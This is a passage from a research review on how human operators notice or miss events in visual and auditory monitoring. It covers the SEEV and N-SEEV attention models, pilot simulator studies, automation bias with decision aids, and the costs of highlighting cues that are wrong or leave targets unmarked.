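| Another area has a weight of 11, and the event's area has a weight of 0.5 | 1/39 | 78 seconds | 68% |

In the second row, the event's area has the same weight as before, but the weights add up to 20 instead of 10, so its share of looks halves. Dimming the event's area to a weight of 0.5 without highlighting anything else would have about the same effect, with an average of 38 seconds and a miss rate of 44%.

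When an event happens in the highlighted area, which has a weight of 11, the operator looks there after 3.6 seconds on average and almost never misses the event. The highlight lowers the overall miss rate if its cue validity, the share of events that happen in the highlighted area, is above about 56%. Below that, the operator would miss fewer events with ten equal areas.

Several of the assumptions are unrealistic. Real looks vary in length and are not independent. An operator who read the ten areas in a fixed order would reach any event within 20 seconds, after about 10 seconds on average, and would miss none. Real events can also attract attention by flashing or moving. Ignoring these two possibilities makes the illustration too pessimistic, but counting every look as noticing makes it too optimistic, because people can look at something and fail to take it in. The weights of 11 and 0.5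 do not come from measurements of how a red frame or a dimmed number affects people. The 30-second deadline is also artificial, because the value of acting usually falls gradually, as it did for the engineers deciding whether to stop a Shuttle burn.

### How N-SEEV adds a new event

The N-SEEV model, in which the N stands for noticing, drops some of these simplifications. *N-SEEV* (Steelman-Allen, McCarley and colleagues, 2009) describes how the model predicts the way people divide attention among parts of a display, how likely they are to shift it from one part to another, and how many eye movements they need to reach a new event.

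The simulation begins with ordinary scanning under SEEV. When an event appears, the software compares images of the display before and after it to calculate how much the change stands out. The farther the event is from where the eyes are resting, the less likely the simulated pilot is to detect it. The simulated visual field can narrow to represent stress or a heavy workload. The software counts fixations, or brief pauses of the eyes, until one lands on the event.

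That number depends on where the eyes are when the event begins, so Gore and colleagues ran each simulation 1,000 times to get a spread of noticing times. They assumed two fixations a second and counted the event as missed if the eyes did not reach it within 15 fixations, or 7.5 seconds.

They also used N-SEEV to vary location and salience separately. When a pale yellow patch turned pale blue on the attitude indicator, near the centre of the instrument panel, the predicted miss rate was 22%. When the same change happened low in the cockpit, between two displays that the simulated pilot rarely looked at, the rate was 57%. On the attitude indicator, an amber or red alert lowered the rate only to 18%. If something disappeared there instead of appearing, the rate was 60%. These predictions suggest that a brighter colour helps little where an operator already looks often, and that removing a marker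 is a poor way to signal a change.

Narrowing the simulated field of view also greatly increased the predicted share of missed events. The model predicted that a pilot monitoring a display of nearby traffic would miss 52% of very surprising events outside the window. When the simulation narrowed attention to represent a pilot also dealing with an engine failure, the figure rose to 83%. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens, in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces*, note that guidance on visual warnings emphasises salience, although the operator's tasks and the rest of the display also affect whether anyone notices an alert. *Attentional Selection and Allocation to Alarm Signals in Complex Environments* (2025) reviews evidence that people respond more slowly and less accurately when they do two demanding tasks at once, though it does not test SEEV.

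### How well the models match pilots' behaviour

In *NT-SEEV*, Wickens, Sebok and colleagues (2009) compared the scanning part of the model with the eye movements of pilots in a realistic Boeing 747 simulator. The correlation between predicted and observed attention was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also compared the model's predictions with results from a simpler experiment in which people had to notice flight-mode changes, small indications that the autopilot has started doing something different. Across that experiment's conditions, the correlations for noticing time and accuracy were above 0.95.

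The higher figure is less impressive than it looks because the researchers chose the scanning rate of two fixations a second and the cutoff of 7.5 seconds by running the model repeatedly until it matched that experiment. With these settings, N-SEEV can reproduce the effects of clutter, layout and salience in one set of data, but this does not show how well it would predict noticing on a new display.

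Steelman and McCarley (2017), in *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces*, report that further experiments, in which people did one monitoring task or several, confirmed that the models predict performance well. But analysts have to choose many of the inputs. *Supervisors' Visual Attention Allocation Modeling Using Hybrid Entropy* (2019) notes that results from SEEV and related models vary significantly with the factors and methods researchers choose. A designer who used SEEV to approve a new highlighting scheme would therefore need to check whether reasonable changes to the inputs changed the result.

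### What pilots missed in 25 simulator studies

The broadest test of N-SEEV used a meta-analysis of events that pilots did not expect. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of 25 studies in fairly or highly realistic flight simulators. The events included an aircraft on the runway, a radio tower near the flight path and a warning light on the instrument panel. Pilots missed 32% of the events.

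Some of the pilots flew with a head-up display, which shows flight information in their forward view. Others had a "highway in the sky", which draws the intended route as a path through the air. In these studies, it was on the instrument panel.

| Comparison | Miss rates |
|---|---|
| First unexpected event / later ones | 48% / 29% |
| First unexpected event / later ones, outside the window | 50% / 23% |
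| First unexpected event / later ones, in the cockpit | 41% / 41% |
| All events in the cockpit / outside the window | 39% / 29% |
| With / without a head-up display, events outside the window | 36% / 27% |
| With / without a head-up display, events in the cockpit | 46% / 51% |
| With / without a highway in the sky, first event outside the window | 55% / 33% |

After one thing had gone wrong, pilots were much better at noticing later events outside the window, which fits the SEEV model, in which people look where they expect change. Their noticing did not improve in the same way for events inside the cockpit, which surprised Wickens and colleagues. Gore and colleagues suggest that pilots bring their expectations from real flying, where faults on the instrument panel are more common than obstacles outside. The first cockpit event may therefore have surprised them less.

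The results for head-up displays are directly relevant to assistants that draw attention to selected information. Pilots using a head-up display missed more events outside the window, even though the display let them keep their heads up. None of the events appeared on the display itself. For events in the cockpit, the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. When Gore and colleagues left out flights with a highway in the sky, which also takes attention away from the window, the overall miss rates were 41% with a head-up display and 26% without one. An earlier meta-analysis found that these displays helped pilots with most tasks but made them worse at detecting very rare events.

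SEEV does not fully explain why pilots missed more events with a head-up display. Gore and colleagues think the display's symbols may physically obscure events behind them, which N-SEEV cannot easily represent, so they left head-up displays out of their test of the model. The higher overall miss rate also came from later events, of which pilots missed 40% with the display and 28% without it. For first events the rates were 37% with the display and 48% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of the pilots without a head-up display in the first-event comparison were using a highway in the sky, which may have raised their miss rate.

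### How far to trust the meta-analysis

Few of the studies compared the same things, so Wickens and colleagues pooled their events and calculated miss rates from the totals. Pooling gives more weight to larger studies, but it can also confuse the effect of one factor with other differences between the studies. For example, a disproportionate number of the first events outside the window came from flights with a highway-in-the-sky display, so some of the apparent effect of surprise may have come from the display. Treating every event as a separate observation also makes the results look more certain than they are, because one pilot could contribute several events.

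Wickens and colleagues had relatively few studies, so they set alpha, the threshold for statistical significance, at 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. If no real differences existed, about one comparison in ten would pass that test by chance. The main effects of expectancy, location and both displays were also significant at 0.05. However, *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), an earlier account of the same project, reported the opposite effect of location, with miss rates of 55% for events outside the window and 19% for events in the cockpit. The effect of location may therefore depend heavily on which events the researchers counted.

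All the evidence came from simulators, many of the studies used a single pilot instead of a crew, and every event had a clear beginning. A slow deterioration such as patient 4's fall in blood pressure might be harder to notice than a sudden warning light.

There is much less evidence about delay than about misses. In the three studies that allowed a comparison, pilots took 2.62 seconds on average to detect a first unexpected event and 1.50 seconds to detect later ones. In three other studies, pilots took 7.86 seconds to respond to traffic outside the window when they had a head-up display and 6.37 seconds when they did not. Both differences are in the direction one would expect from the miss rates, but neither was statistically significant.

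Two other studies recorded what happened when an automated detection aid failed to report an event. Pilots who had been relying on the aid took 7.65 seconds to respond, and pilots without an aid took 5.05 seconds. Relying on the aid may have delayed the response by 2.6 seconds, but the times varied so much that the difference could well be chance.

Pilots also responded to critical events, such as engine failures, in about 5 seconds, and to less critical ones, such as autopilot malfunctions, in about 14 seconds. SEEV would predict this difference if value speeds up noticing. Gore and colleagues report that the difference was not significant (p = 0.18), but their test statistic, t(14) = 2.69, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. Critical events may also have been more conspicuous, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of value.

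### N-SEEV's predictions for the missed events

Wickens and colleagues used N-SEEV to predict miss rates for six of the conditions in the meta-analysis. The predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the observed rates. All six were within 14 percentage points of the observed rate, and four were within 7. The model correctly predicted that pilots would miss more events when they were very surprising, when they happened in the cockpit, and when a highway-in-the-sky display drew attention away from the window.

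Six points are few for a correlation. One condition, a later event outside the window, appears twice because it belongs to two of the comparisons, and counting it once lowers the correlation to about 0.67. The researchers also chose some settings partly because they matched the meta-analysis well. For example, they tried two values for the expectancy of later events and kept the one that fitted better. In the earlier account, they called the test "postdictive" because they already had the results when they ran the model.

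The model was least accurate in predicting the effect of surprise, which matters most for rare events. It predicted miss rates of 39% for first events outside the window and 29% for later ones, a gap of 10 points, but the observed gap was 27 points. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the extra highway-in-the-sky flights among the first events may have widened the observed gap. They also suggest that a first failure may differ in kind from later ones because the pilot has not yet realised that anything could go wrong. If so, a model that represents surprise only by lowering a number for expectancy will underestimate how often operators miss an event they have never considered.

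### Is it expectancy or salience?

In the 1950s and 1960s, the psychologist John Senders found that people looked more often at dials whose pointers moved faster, and he argued that they had learned how often each dial needed checking. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, questioned how much of people's scanning comes from such expectancy. They tested whether people also use movement they see out of the corner of the eye.

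In one experiment, 33 students watched one-minute videos of six dials and were asked to press a key whenever a pointer crossed a line. In half of the trials, they could see only a circle, slightly larger than one dial, around the point where they were looking. A key press counted only if it came within half a second of the crossing. Students caught 46.8% of the crossings with the full view and 31.1% with the circle. The circle also greatly weakened their tendency to look more at the faster dials, and it eliminated their tendency to look at a dial while its pointer was moving quickly.

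This makes SEEV's salience and expectancy terms harder to separate. The model estimates expectancy from how often an area changes, but frequent changes also produce more movement to catch the eye. An assistant that made this movement fainter might therefore reduce how much the operator looks at the area by more than a designer would predict if they treated the operator's scanning as learned.

Practice could reduce that dependence. The students watched only seven minutes of video in each condition, while some of Senders's participants practised for up to 30 hours. Even within a minute, the students shifted their attention towards the faster dials, including when they could see only one dial at a time. Experienced operators know their displays far better, so they may have stronger expectations to guide them when salience is low. Those expectations would not help with an event they have learned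 not to expect.

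## Why do operators look at information and still miss it?

The N-SEEV model counts an event as noticed once the simulated eyes land on it. But people can look at or near an item and move on before they have registered it. *Errors in visual search* (Li, Wolfe and Hulleman, 2025) cites a finding by Wu and Wolfe that when people's eyes were already very close to their target, their next fixation went to it only about half the time. When it went elsewhere, they usually still found the target because their eyes came back later.

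Such failures delay noticing even when the operator eventually catches the event. Suppose the operator watching ten equally prominent areas notices an event on only half of the looks at it. The average noticing time then doubles from 20 seconds to 40, and the miss rate after 30 seconds rises from 21% to 46%. In the earlier example, a strong highlight on another area had the same effect by halving the number of looks at the event.

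### Search errors and recognition errors

In 1978, Kundel and colleagues used eye tracking to classify the mistakes people make when looking for lung nodules. In a search error, the person never looks near enough to the nodule to detect it. In a recognition error, the person looks at the nodule only briefly and does not report it. In a decision error, the person looks at the nodule for a long time but misjudges what it is. Li and colleagues cite estimates that search and recognition errors together make up 60–80% of radiologists' mistakes.

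An eye tracker measures where the gaze rests and for how long, but researchers have to decide how close the gaze must be to an item to count as looking at it. A gaze 2 degrees to one side, or about 2 centimetres on a screen 56 centimetres away, may be close enough to identify a bold letter but not a faint one. If researchers set the limit too wide, they will count some search errors as recognition errors. The tracker also cannot record what someone is thinking about. The nurse could look at patient 4's blood pressure while thinking about patient 2's drip, and the recording would look the same as if the nurse had read the number.

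### How boxes around every item reduce misses

A second look may not help an operator who has missed an item once. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024) tested this in *Errors in visual search* by having volunteers search the same displays twice for a letter T among Ls. If misses happen at random, the chance of missing a target both times is the product of the two miss rates, but if something about the display causes the miss, the same person will miss the same target again.

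Suppose someone is shown the same targets twice and misses 20% each time. Random misses would leave 4% of the targets missed both times, and fully repeatable misses would leave 20%. If the person misses the same 12% both times, the model used by Li and colleagues implies that they would always miss about 11% of the targets and would miss a random 10% of the rest on each showing.

Misses were almost entirely random when the letters were white on plain grey, but some became repeatable, especially for faint targets, when the letters varied in brightness and the background was mottled like a mammogram. A second check by the same person therefore gives less protection for faint items than the miss rate for those items would suggest.

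Li and colleagues then tried three kinds of cue, each with about 20 online volunteers. In one experiment, a yellow dot jumped to a random place every half second. In another, they told volunteers to follow a square outline as it spiralled from the centre of the display to the edge. Neither cue reduced misses. In the last experiment, a yellow box appeared around every letter. The boxes reduced misses, mainly the repeatable ones, but slowed people down. They added about 0.4 seconds when there was a T to find and 1.2 seconds when there was none, after adjusting for the change in speed on repeated displays without boxes.

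The 2025 study used eye tracking to find out why the boxes worked. The boxes might have directed people's eyes to letters they would otherwise have skipped, which would reduce search errors. They might instead have helped people process letters they were already looking at, which would reduce recognition errors without bringing their eyes any closer to the missed targets.

Two groups of 20 psychology students searched displays of 24 letters. Half the displays contained a T. In the first experiment, each student saw 384 displays once with boxes and once without. The boxes reliably reduced misses only for the faintest targets, whose grey level differed from the background by 15 on a scale from 0 to 255. The second experiment, which excluded two students for poor performance, found the same benefit for the faintest targets.

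When students missed a faint T without boxes, their closest fixation was usually well away from it. With boxes, they looked almost as close to the targets they missed as to the ones they found. Li and colleagues concluded that the boxes worked mainly by directing the eyes better, and that most of the remaining misses of faint targets were recognition errors. They inferred this from the distances and did not classify each miss. Students' fixations were also shorter with boxes, so the boxes may have made the letters somewhat easier to process.

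The boxes did not reliably slow people down in the first experiment, but in the second they slowed the search for targets that were easier to see. Li and colleagues suspect that familiarity made the difference, because boxes appeared on half of the displays in the first experiment and only a quarter in the second. In both experiments, the boxes marked every letter equally, unlike an assistant that marks only the items it ranks highest. The students also knew exactly what they were looking for, but an operator facing a new fault may not.

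### Automation complacency and automation bias

Many assistants mark items and also offer a diagnosis. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it seems to be working. Automation bias means giving its advice too much weight compared with other evidence. The two overlap when someone accepts a diagnosis without checking it.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested both with 56 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, the students had to identify the cause and order the right repair. A control group of 14 worked without help. The other 42 had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and for some it also recommended actions or carried them out after the student approved. To check a diagnosis, a student clicked on readings such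 as tank levels and flow rates, which then appeared for 10 seconds.

The aid diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly. On these, the students who used it chose the right repair almost every time, compared with about 91% in the control group. The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. In the control group, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly. All the students with the aid had been told beforehand that it could be wrong and that they should check it.

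Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 7 had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. The other 11 had opened every one, so they had brought the contradicting information up on their own screens. In earlier experiments with a similar task, 21% to 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, but most of those who did had not checked it properly.

The students who followed the wrong diagnosis also spent less time on each reading than those who rejected it. The two groups had spent similar amounts of time while the aid was right, but when it was wrong, the students who caught the mistake slowed down and the others kept their usual pace. This suggests that many of the others did not notice the contradiction, since someone who saw it and weighed it against the aid's advice would probably have paused. But it does not show that reading quickly caused the error, because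 noticing something odd is itself a reason to keep looking. Manzey and colleagues recorded clicks, not eye movements, so some students may have opened a reading without looking at it properly.

From this experiment and a second one, Manzey and colleagues concluded that people can follow wrong advice for several reasons. They may not check all the evidence, they may notice a contradiction and dismiss it, or they may look at the evidence with too little attention to take it in. The second experiment also suggested that seeing the aid fail affects people more than seeing it give a run of correct advice.

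Students also skipped more checks when checking took more effort. While the aid was right, they completed 97.6% of the necessary checks when a diagnosis required only two readings, but 91.1% for the most complex faults, which also required them to intervene in the system and see what happened. The students whose aid would carry out the repair itself skipped the most checks on these complex faults, but they were no more likely than the others to follow the wrong diagnosis. With 14 people in each group, however, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

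Other studies have found the same mixture of benefit and harm. Loft (2023) reports in *Automated decision aids* that, compared with having no aid, people looking for conflicts between aircraft were more accurate when the aid was right but made more errors when it was wrong. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Wrong advice made the pilots' decisions worse than having no aid, even though they could feel the aircraft moving in ways that contradicted the advice. The harm was greater when the aid recommended a response as well as naming the type of icing.

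### Missed audible alarms

People can also miss sounds, even though hearing doesn't depend on where they look. Inattentional deafness is the failure to perceive an audible sound while attending to something else. In *Inattentional Deafness in Simulated Air Traffic Control Tasks*, Giraudet, Bérenger and colleagues (2014) analysed results from 36 students who guided an aircraft along a route on a screen and clicked on visual alerts from other aircraft around it. A tone sounded every few seconds. Most tones were low, but about one in five was high, and the students had to respond to these as alarms by pressing a button.

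In *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2016) gave 20 other students a harder version of the task. The software no longer supplied the aircraft's headings, so the students had to work them out in their heads. Halfway through each run, a second aircraft appeared, which they also had to guide.

| Task | Unreported alarms in Giraudet and colleagues | Unreported alarms in Causse and colleagues |
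|---|---|---|
| Listening for alarms only | 1% | 2% |
| Also guiding one aircraft | 4.6% | 28.8% |
| Also guiding two aircraft | Not tested | 46.2% |

The students in the harder version could hear the alarms, since 18 of the 20 reported every one when they had nothing else to do. Guiding two aircraft instead of one made them miss more alarms but did not measurably slow the responses they did make, which took about 1.5 to 1.7 seconds. They also did not press the button more often for ordinary tones, which suggests that they were not simply confusing the two pitches.

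The students may have heard some of the alarms they didn't report. They lost points for mistakes with the aircraft but not for ignoring an alarm, so they had a reason to ignore some. The second aircraft also always arrived in the second half of a run, so tiredness could have contributed to the higher miss rate. Because the students were waiting for the alarms, the experiments tested divided attention more than whether they would notice something completely unexpected.

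Giraudet and colleagues measured the P300, an electrical brain response that usually appears 300 to 500 milliseconds after a stimulus and becomes smaller when attention is elsewhere. It was smaller for the alarms that students failed to report than for alarms in the listening-only task. This makes it less likely that the students had fully processed those alarms and merely neglected to press the button. But such recordings are noisy, and there were few missed alarms to average.

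Causse and colleagues found that students' pupils were smaller just before an alarm they failed to report than before one they reported. This was unexpected because mental effort usually makes pupils larger, and the students missed more alarms when they had more work. The researchers suggest that the students' attention lapsed briefly while they were under a heavy load. If so, an operator who is working hard could still miss an alarm because of a lapse of a second or two.

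Adding more aircraft around the edge of the screen did not significantly affect the number of missed alarms in either study. Macdonald and Lavie, by contrast, had found that 79% of people failed to notice a single tone during a difficult visual task. Causse and colleagues think that this task, comparing the lengths of lines, may have required more mental effort as well as more looking. They attribute many of the misses in their own study to the mental arithmetic. Even with one aircraft, their students' miss rate was about six times that of the students in the earlier experiment.

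An assistant that does such calculations might therefore help operators hear alarms. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies tested different groups of people and their tasks differed in other ways. For example, all the students in the later study had a type of visual alert that is hard to notice, whereas half of those in the earlier study had a more elaborate one.

### Do missed items leave a trace?

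If people process a missed item without becoming aware of it, they might be able to answer questions about it. A meta-analysis of inattentional blindness experiments found weak evidence for this. Many of the studies were too small, and the apparent effect disappeared after a correction for the tendency to publish positive results. The meta-analysis called for larger, preregistered experiments.

Nartker and colleagues ran five experiments with about 25,000 people. One tested whether people could tell which side a red line had appeared on. In another, the line could be red or blue, and people who said they had noticed nothing unusual still identified its colour better than chance as a group. Their sensitivity (d′) was 0.38, where 0 means guessing. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.73, so the result for colour alone is not very secure.

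These group results have more than one possible explanation. For example, 63.6% of the answers about the line's position were correct among people who denied noticing anything. This could mean that about 27% of them knew the side and the rest guessed, or that all of them had a faint impression of the line. Nartker and colleagues therefore asked people in another experiment how confident they were. Even those who were confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group, so the effect did not come only from people who were unsure when they answered no.

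Nartker and colleagues also measured how reluctant people were to say they had noticed something. A person might have a vague impression of something but doubt that it counts as unusual, or worry that mentioning it would suggest they had neglected the main task. In the fifth experiment, 71% of those shown an extra item said they had noticed something, as did about 7% of those shown none. The standard model predicts that these figures would be about 84% and 16% if people had the same sensitivity but no preference for either answer. The share of people who denied noticing a real item would then fall from 29% to 16%, so on this model nearly half of the apparent blindness comes from reluctance to say yes.

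Operators often miss things they are supposed to find, unlike the extra line, which had nothing to do with the task. The conference poster *I'll ask you again* (Ernst and Wolfe, 2026) tested this kind of miss by asking people to look for three specific pictures and for anything from three categories. Whenever someone missed a target, the next display contained the same target in a random place among other objects. The searchers did not know that missed targets would reappear, and they got no feedback on their misses.

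| Type of target | Found in a normal display | Found when repeated after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Specific picture | 94% | 80% |
| Any member of a category | 85% | 62% |

People were much more likely than usual to miss a target they had just missed, but when they did find it, their eyes reached it faster than in a normal display. Ernst and Wolfe suggest that people had partly processed the target the first time, which prepared them to find it when the display was repeated. Alternatively, people may have given up early on some of the repeated displays, so that the targets they found were mostly ones their eyes happened to reach quickly. In either case, any partial processing of the target in the first display often failed to prevent a second miss.

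### What it means to say that information was "not perceived"

A person can be somewhat sensitive to an item without noticing it and taking it in. If "not perceived" means that the item had no effect on the person, then the person's saying they noticed nothing is poor evidence for that claim, given the results of Nartker and colleagues. If it means that the person did not take the item in well enough to report it or act on it, those results are compatible with the claim, but some people who say they noticed nothing will have noticed something and been unsure.

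Records of behaviour also have limits. The 11 students opened every reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis, but their clicks show only that the information was available. Some may have overlooked the contradiction, and others may have seen it but trusted the aid anyway.

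## What happens to items the assistant does not highlight?

Highlighting one item can delay an operator's response to the others, so the overall benefit of highlighting depends on cue validity, which is how often the highlighted item is the one that matters.

Suppose an operator takes 5 seconds on average to find a target without help, 2 seconds when the assistant has highlighted it, and 8 seconds when the assistant has highlighted something else. These figures are only illustrative. If v is the cue validity, then:

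average search time = 2v + 8(1 − v)

At 90% validity, a target takes 2.6 seconds to find on average, about half the unaided time, but one target in ten takes 8 seconds. At 50% validity, highlighting no longer saves time on average.

In time-critical work, a faster average search can hide serious harm. Suppose every search takes exactly the time given above and action is useless after 6 seconds. Without highlighting, the operator finds every target in time. With highlighting at 90% validity, the average search is much faster, but the operator finds one target in ten too late.

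The average also weights all targets equally. Over ten targets, highlighting saves a total of 27 seconds on the nine it marks and adds 3 seconds on the one it doesn't. Highlighting does more harm than good overall if each second of delay is more than nine times as harmful for the unmarked target as for a marked one. This could happen with an assistant that reliably recognises routine problems but misses a rare and dangerous one.

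Fisher and Tan (1989), in *Visual Displays*, called the finding that highlighting does not always shorten a search the "highlighting paradox". They argued that the result depends on cue validity (how often the highlighting marks the target) and on how often people look at the highlighted items first. Operators who ignore the highlighting get no benefit when it is right, but they are also hindered little when it is wrong.

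### How much can a wrong cue cost?

*Visual Search in Augmented Reality* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues) measured the benefit of a cue that was always right. People wearing a see-through headset searched a real room for a target among 32 objects made of toy blocks. They took 10.2 seconds on average without help and 4.87 seconds when the headset displayed an arrow pointing to the target. Their error rate fell from 18.8% to 7.3%.

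Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, explain these times with a simple model of search. A person inspects objects one at a time until they find the target, on average halfway through. With n objects, the search takes an average of a + nT/2 seconds, where T is the time to inspect and reject one object, and a is the time to confirm the target and respond. With a perfect arrow, it takes only a + T. Warden and colleagues estimated T at about 0.3 seconds and a at 4.6 seconds from the first experiment.

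In this model, a wrong arrow would delay someone by about 0.3 seconds if they rejected the object it pointed to at the usual speed, but might delay them by more than 4 seconds if they examined that object as carefully as they would the real target. The model leaves out the worse possibility that the person accepts the wrong object and stops searching.

The 2023 experiment tested how often that happens. In it, 56 psychology students searched for a target among 48 objects with no cue, an arrow, a small map that marked the target's position, or an icon. The icon was a picture of the target that stayed in view but did not show its location. Every cue was right for half of the students. The experimenters warned the other half that cues could be wrong, and 17% of the cues those students saw indicated a lookalike. When a cue was wrong, the target was not in the room, and the correct response was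 to select a blue block that meant "not present".

| Cue | Accuracy when the cue was right | Accuracy when the cue was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
| Icon | 80% | 43% |

Without a cue, accuracy was about 65%. (The paper gives 57% for wrong icons at one point, but 43% fits the rest of its analysis.) The map produced almost the same pattern as the arrow.

Each student in the second group saw ten right arrows and two wrong ones, which gives an overall accuracy of about 76%. The arrow was therefore still better than no cue. If the two accuracy figures for the arrow stayed the same at other levels of validity, it would stop improving accuracy once validity fell below 68%. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar threshold from earlier research, which found that aids less than about 70–75% reliable may be worse than no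 aid. By the same calculation, students would be more accurate with the icon than with the arrow at any validity below 77%. But they searched more slowly with the icon than with no cue.

Students using the arrow had to compare the object it pointed to with their memory of the target, while students using the icon could still see the picture. Some of the errors with wrong arrows may therefore have come from poor memory rather than too much trust in the arrow. But poor memory can't explain most of them, because students with no cue also relied on memory and were right far more often.

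Students who rejected a wrong arrow took 41 seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds for those who followed it. Checking that a target is absent can mean inspecting all 48 objects, so a correct rejection may come too late to help in an emergency. The 41-second figure is imprecise because it comes from only about seven trials.

### Road hazards outside the highlight

The 2023 experiment measured how often people follow a wrong cue. It did not measure how often they miss a real target that the assistant has left unmarked, because the real target was absent whenever the cue was wrong. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and colleagues tested such misses more directly in *Effects of temporal and spatiotemporal cues on detection of dynamic road hazards* (2021), in which 100 licensed drivers watched dashboard-camera videos on their own computers. Every video contained a near-collision, and the drivers pressed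 a key to indicate whether the hazard was on the left or the right.

In one set of videos, an expanding red ring appeared for a sixth of a second as the hazard began. Half the rings surrounded the hazard, and the other half surrounded something harmless on the opposite side, such as another vehicle or a road sign. In another set, a red bar flashed along the bottom of the picture as the hazard began, but it didn't show where the hazard was.

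| Cue | Correct side | Time taken when correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 542 milliseconds |
| Ring around the hazard | 88.2% | 479 milliseconds |
| Ring around something harmless | 76.1% | 600 milliseconds |
| Bar with no location | 85.2% | 481 milliseconds |

A misplaced ring nearly doubled the error rate, from 12.9% to 23.9%. It may also have slowed the drivers who still chose the correct side, but the 58-millisecond difference from no cue was just short of statistical significance. A ring around the hazard made drivers reliably faster but not reliably more accurate.

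These results can replace the invented numbers in the formula for average search time. At the 50% validity the drivers experienced, the ring saved almost no time on average and reduced overall accuracy from 87% to 82%. At 90% validity, it would save about 50 milliseconds and leave accuracy almost unchanged. Accuracy would improve only if validity were above about 91%, and perhaps not even then, because the 1.1-point benefit of a correct ring could be due to chance.

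This calculation assumes that drivers would respond to each ring the same way even if most rings were right. But they would probably rely on the rings more, which could increase both the benefit of a correct ring and the harm of a misplaced one.

A wrong answer also does not prove that the driver missed the hazard. The misplaced ring was always on the opposite side from the hazard, so a driver who saw both but judged the ringed vehicle more dangerous would also have answered incorrectly. For a real driver, that misjudgment might be just as dangerous as missing the hazard.

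The bar made drivers about as fast as the correctly placed ring did, without a reliable loss of accuracy. Much of the ring's benefit may therefore have come from alerting drivers that something was happening rather than showing them where. But the bar's timing was always right, which would be hard to achieve in a real car.

### Urgent targets that the assistant never cues

Operators often have to watch for several kinds of problem when the assistant can recognise only some of them. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull studied this situation in research on helmet-mounted displays for soldiers, including *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (1998), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, and *Target cuing in visual search* (1999). Participants searched a simulated landscape for military targets. The display cued the targets they expected to find, but never the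 nuclear weapon, which was rarer and had higher priority.

Warden's doctoral dissertation, *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (2024), reviews these experiments. The cues helped people find the expected targets but drew their attention away from the nuclear weapon. Warden describes this as attentional tunnelling, in which a person attends to one source of information for too long and so fails to notice something elsewhere.

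Tunnelling may not be the only cause. In *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, Warden and colleagues point out that the images on a head-mounted display also clutter the view and can make small uncued targets harder to detect. Pilots with head-up displays may miss events outside the window for the same reason. Making the cue smaller or moving it could help if clutter is the cause, but would help less if the operator's attention is fixed on the cued target.

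Yeh and Wickens (2001) also tested cues that were sometimes wrong. Warden reports that, compared with people whose cues were always right, people given these cues were worse at finding the cued targets but better at finding the uncued, high-priority ones. When a cue marked the wrong object, people accepted that object as the target 40% of the time. Warden suggests that people trusted the unreliable cue less, so they attended to a wider area.

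If this explanation is right, the 8 seconds needed to find an unhighlighted target in the first example should vary with cue validity. An assistant with more valid cues leaves fewer targets unhighlighted, but operators may rely on the cues more and take longer to find each of those targets.

Warden ran three new experiments with a similar combination of targets. In the first, 54 students viewed photographs of open ground on a very wide screen and searched up to 37 objects for a routine one, such as a particular rock, log or piece of metal. A cue usually marked the routine object. On about one trial in six, the photograph also contained an explosive device, which the assistant never cued. Warden had told the students that finding the explosive took priority. The second experiment used an augmented-reality headset, and in the third, participants moved along a path in virtual reality.

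Cues improved the search for routine objects in all three experiments. Participants often followed wrong cues, and were slightly more likely to do so when shown two cues at once. Warden also found that participants tended to miss the explosive when they had a cue, but describes this only as a trend. These experiments are therefore weaker evidence of tunnelling than the earlier military studies.

The design of the first experiment may have made the explosive easier to notice than an unmarked danger would be in real work. An explosive appeared about 32 times in each student's 192 trials, so students had good reason to keep looking for it. It was also always within about 17 centimetres of the routine object, so a cue to that object brought the student's eyes fairly close to the explosive. In a real control room, an unmarked danger could be on another screen.

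*Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (Nicoll, 2024), a thesis from Flinders University in Australia, suggests that how often an uncued item appears may affect whether people miss it. Participants played a video game based on military surveillance and clicked on any threat they saw. A cue could mark the common threats, but one rare threat was never cued. In the first experiment, the rare threat appeared repeatedly, and each participant played both with and without cues. Cues improved responses to the common threats, and participants showed only a trend towards missing the rare threat more often.

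In the second experiment, the rare threat appeared only once, and each participant played with one type of cue or with none. Participants with cues were more likely to miss the threat. This fits the flight simulator results, in which pilots were much more likely to miss the first unexpected event than later ones. But Nicoll also switched from comparing each participant's results across conditions to comparing separate groups, so the difference between the experiments can't be attributed to surprise alone.

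The second experiment also included cues that gave no useful information about the threats. These increased misses too, but participants' patterns of attention were different. When Nicoll repeated the experiment in virtual reality, informative cues had much the same effect as before, but results with uninformative cues were closer to those with no cue. Nicoll concludes that informative cues draw attention to whatever they mark, while uninformative ones act as clutter, whose effect depends on the setting. An assistant can therefore make people miss an unmarked threat even when all its cues are correct.

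### Warnings that do not indicate a place

An unreliable warning does not always make people worse at noticing hazards. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) used similar dashboard-camera videos but replaced the red ring with three beeps, which did not indicate the hazard's location.

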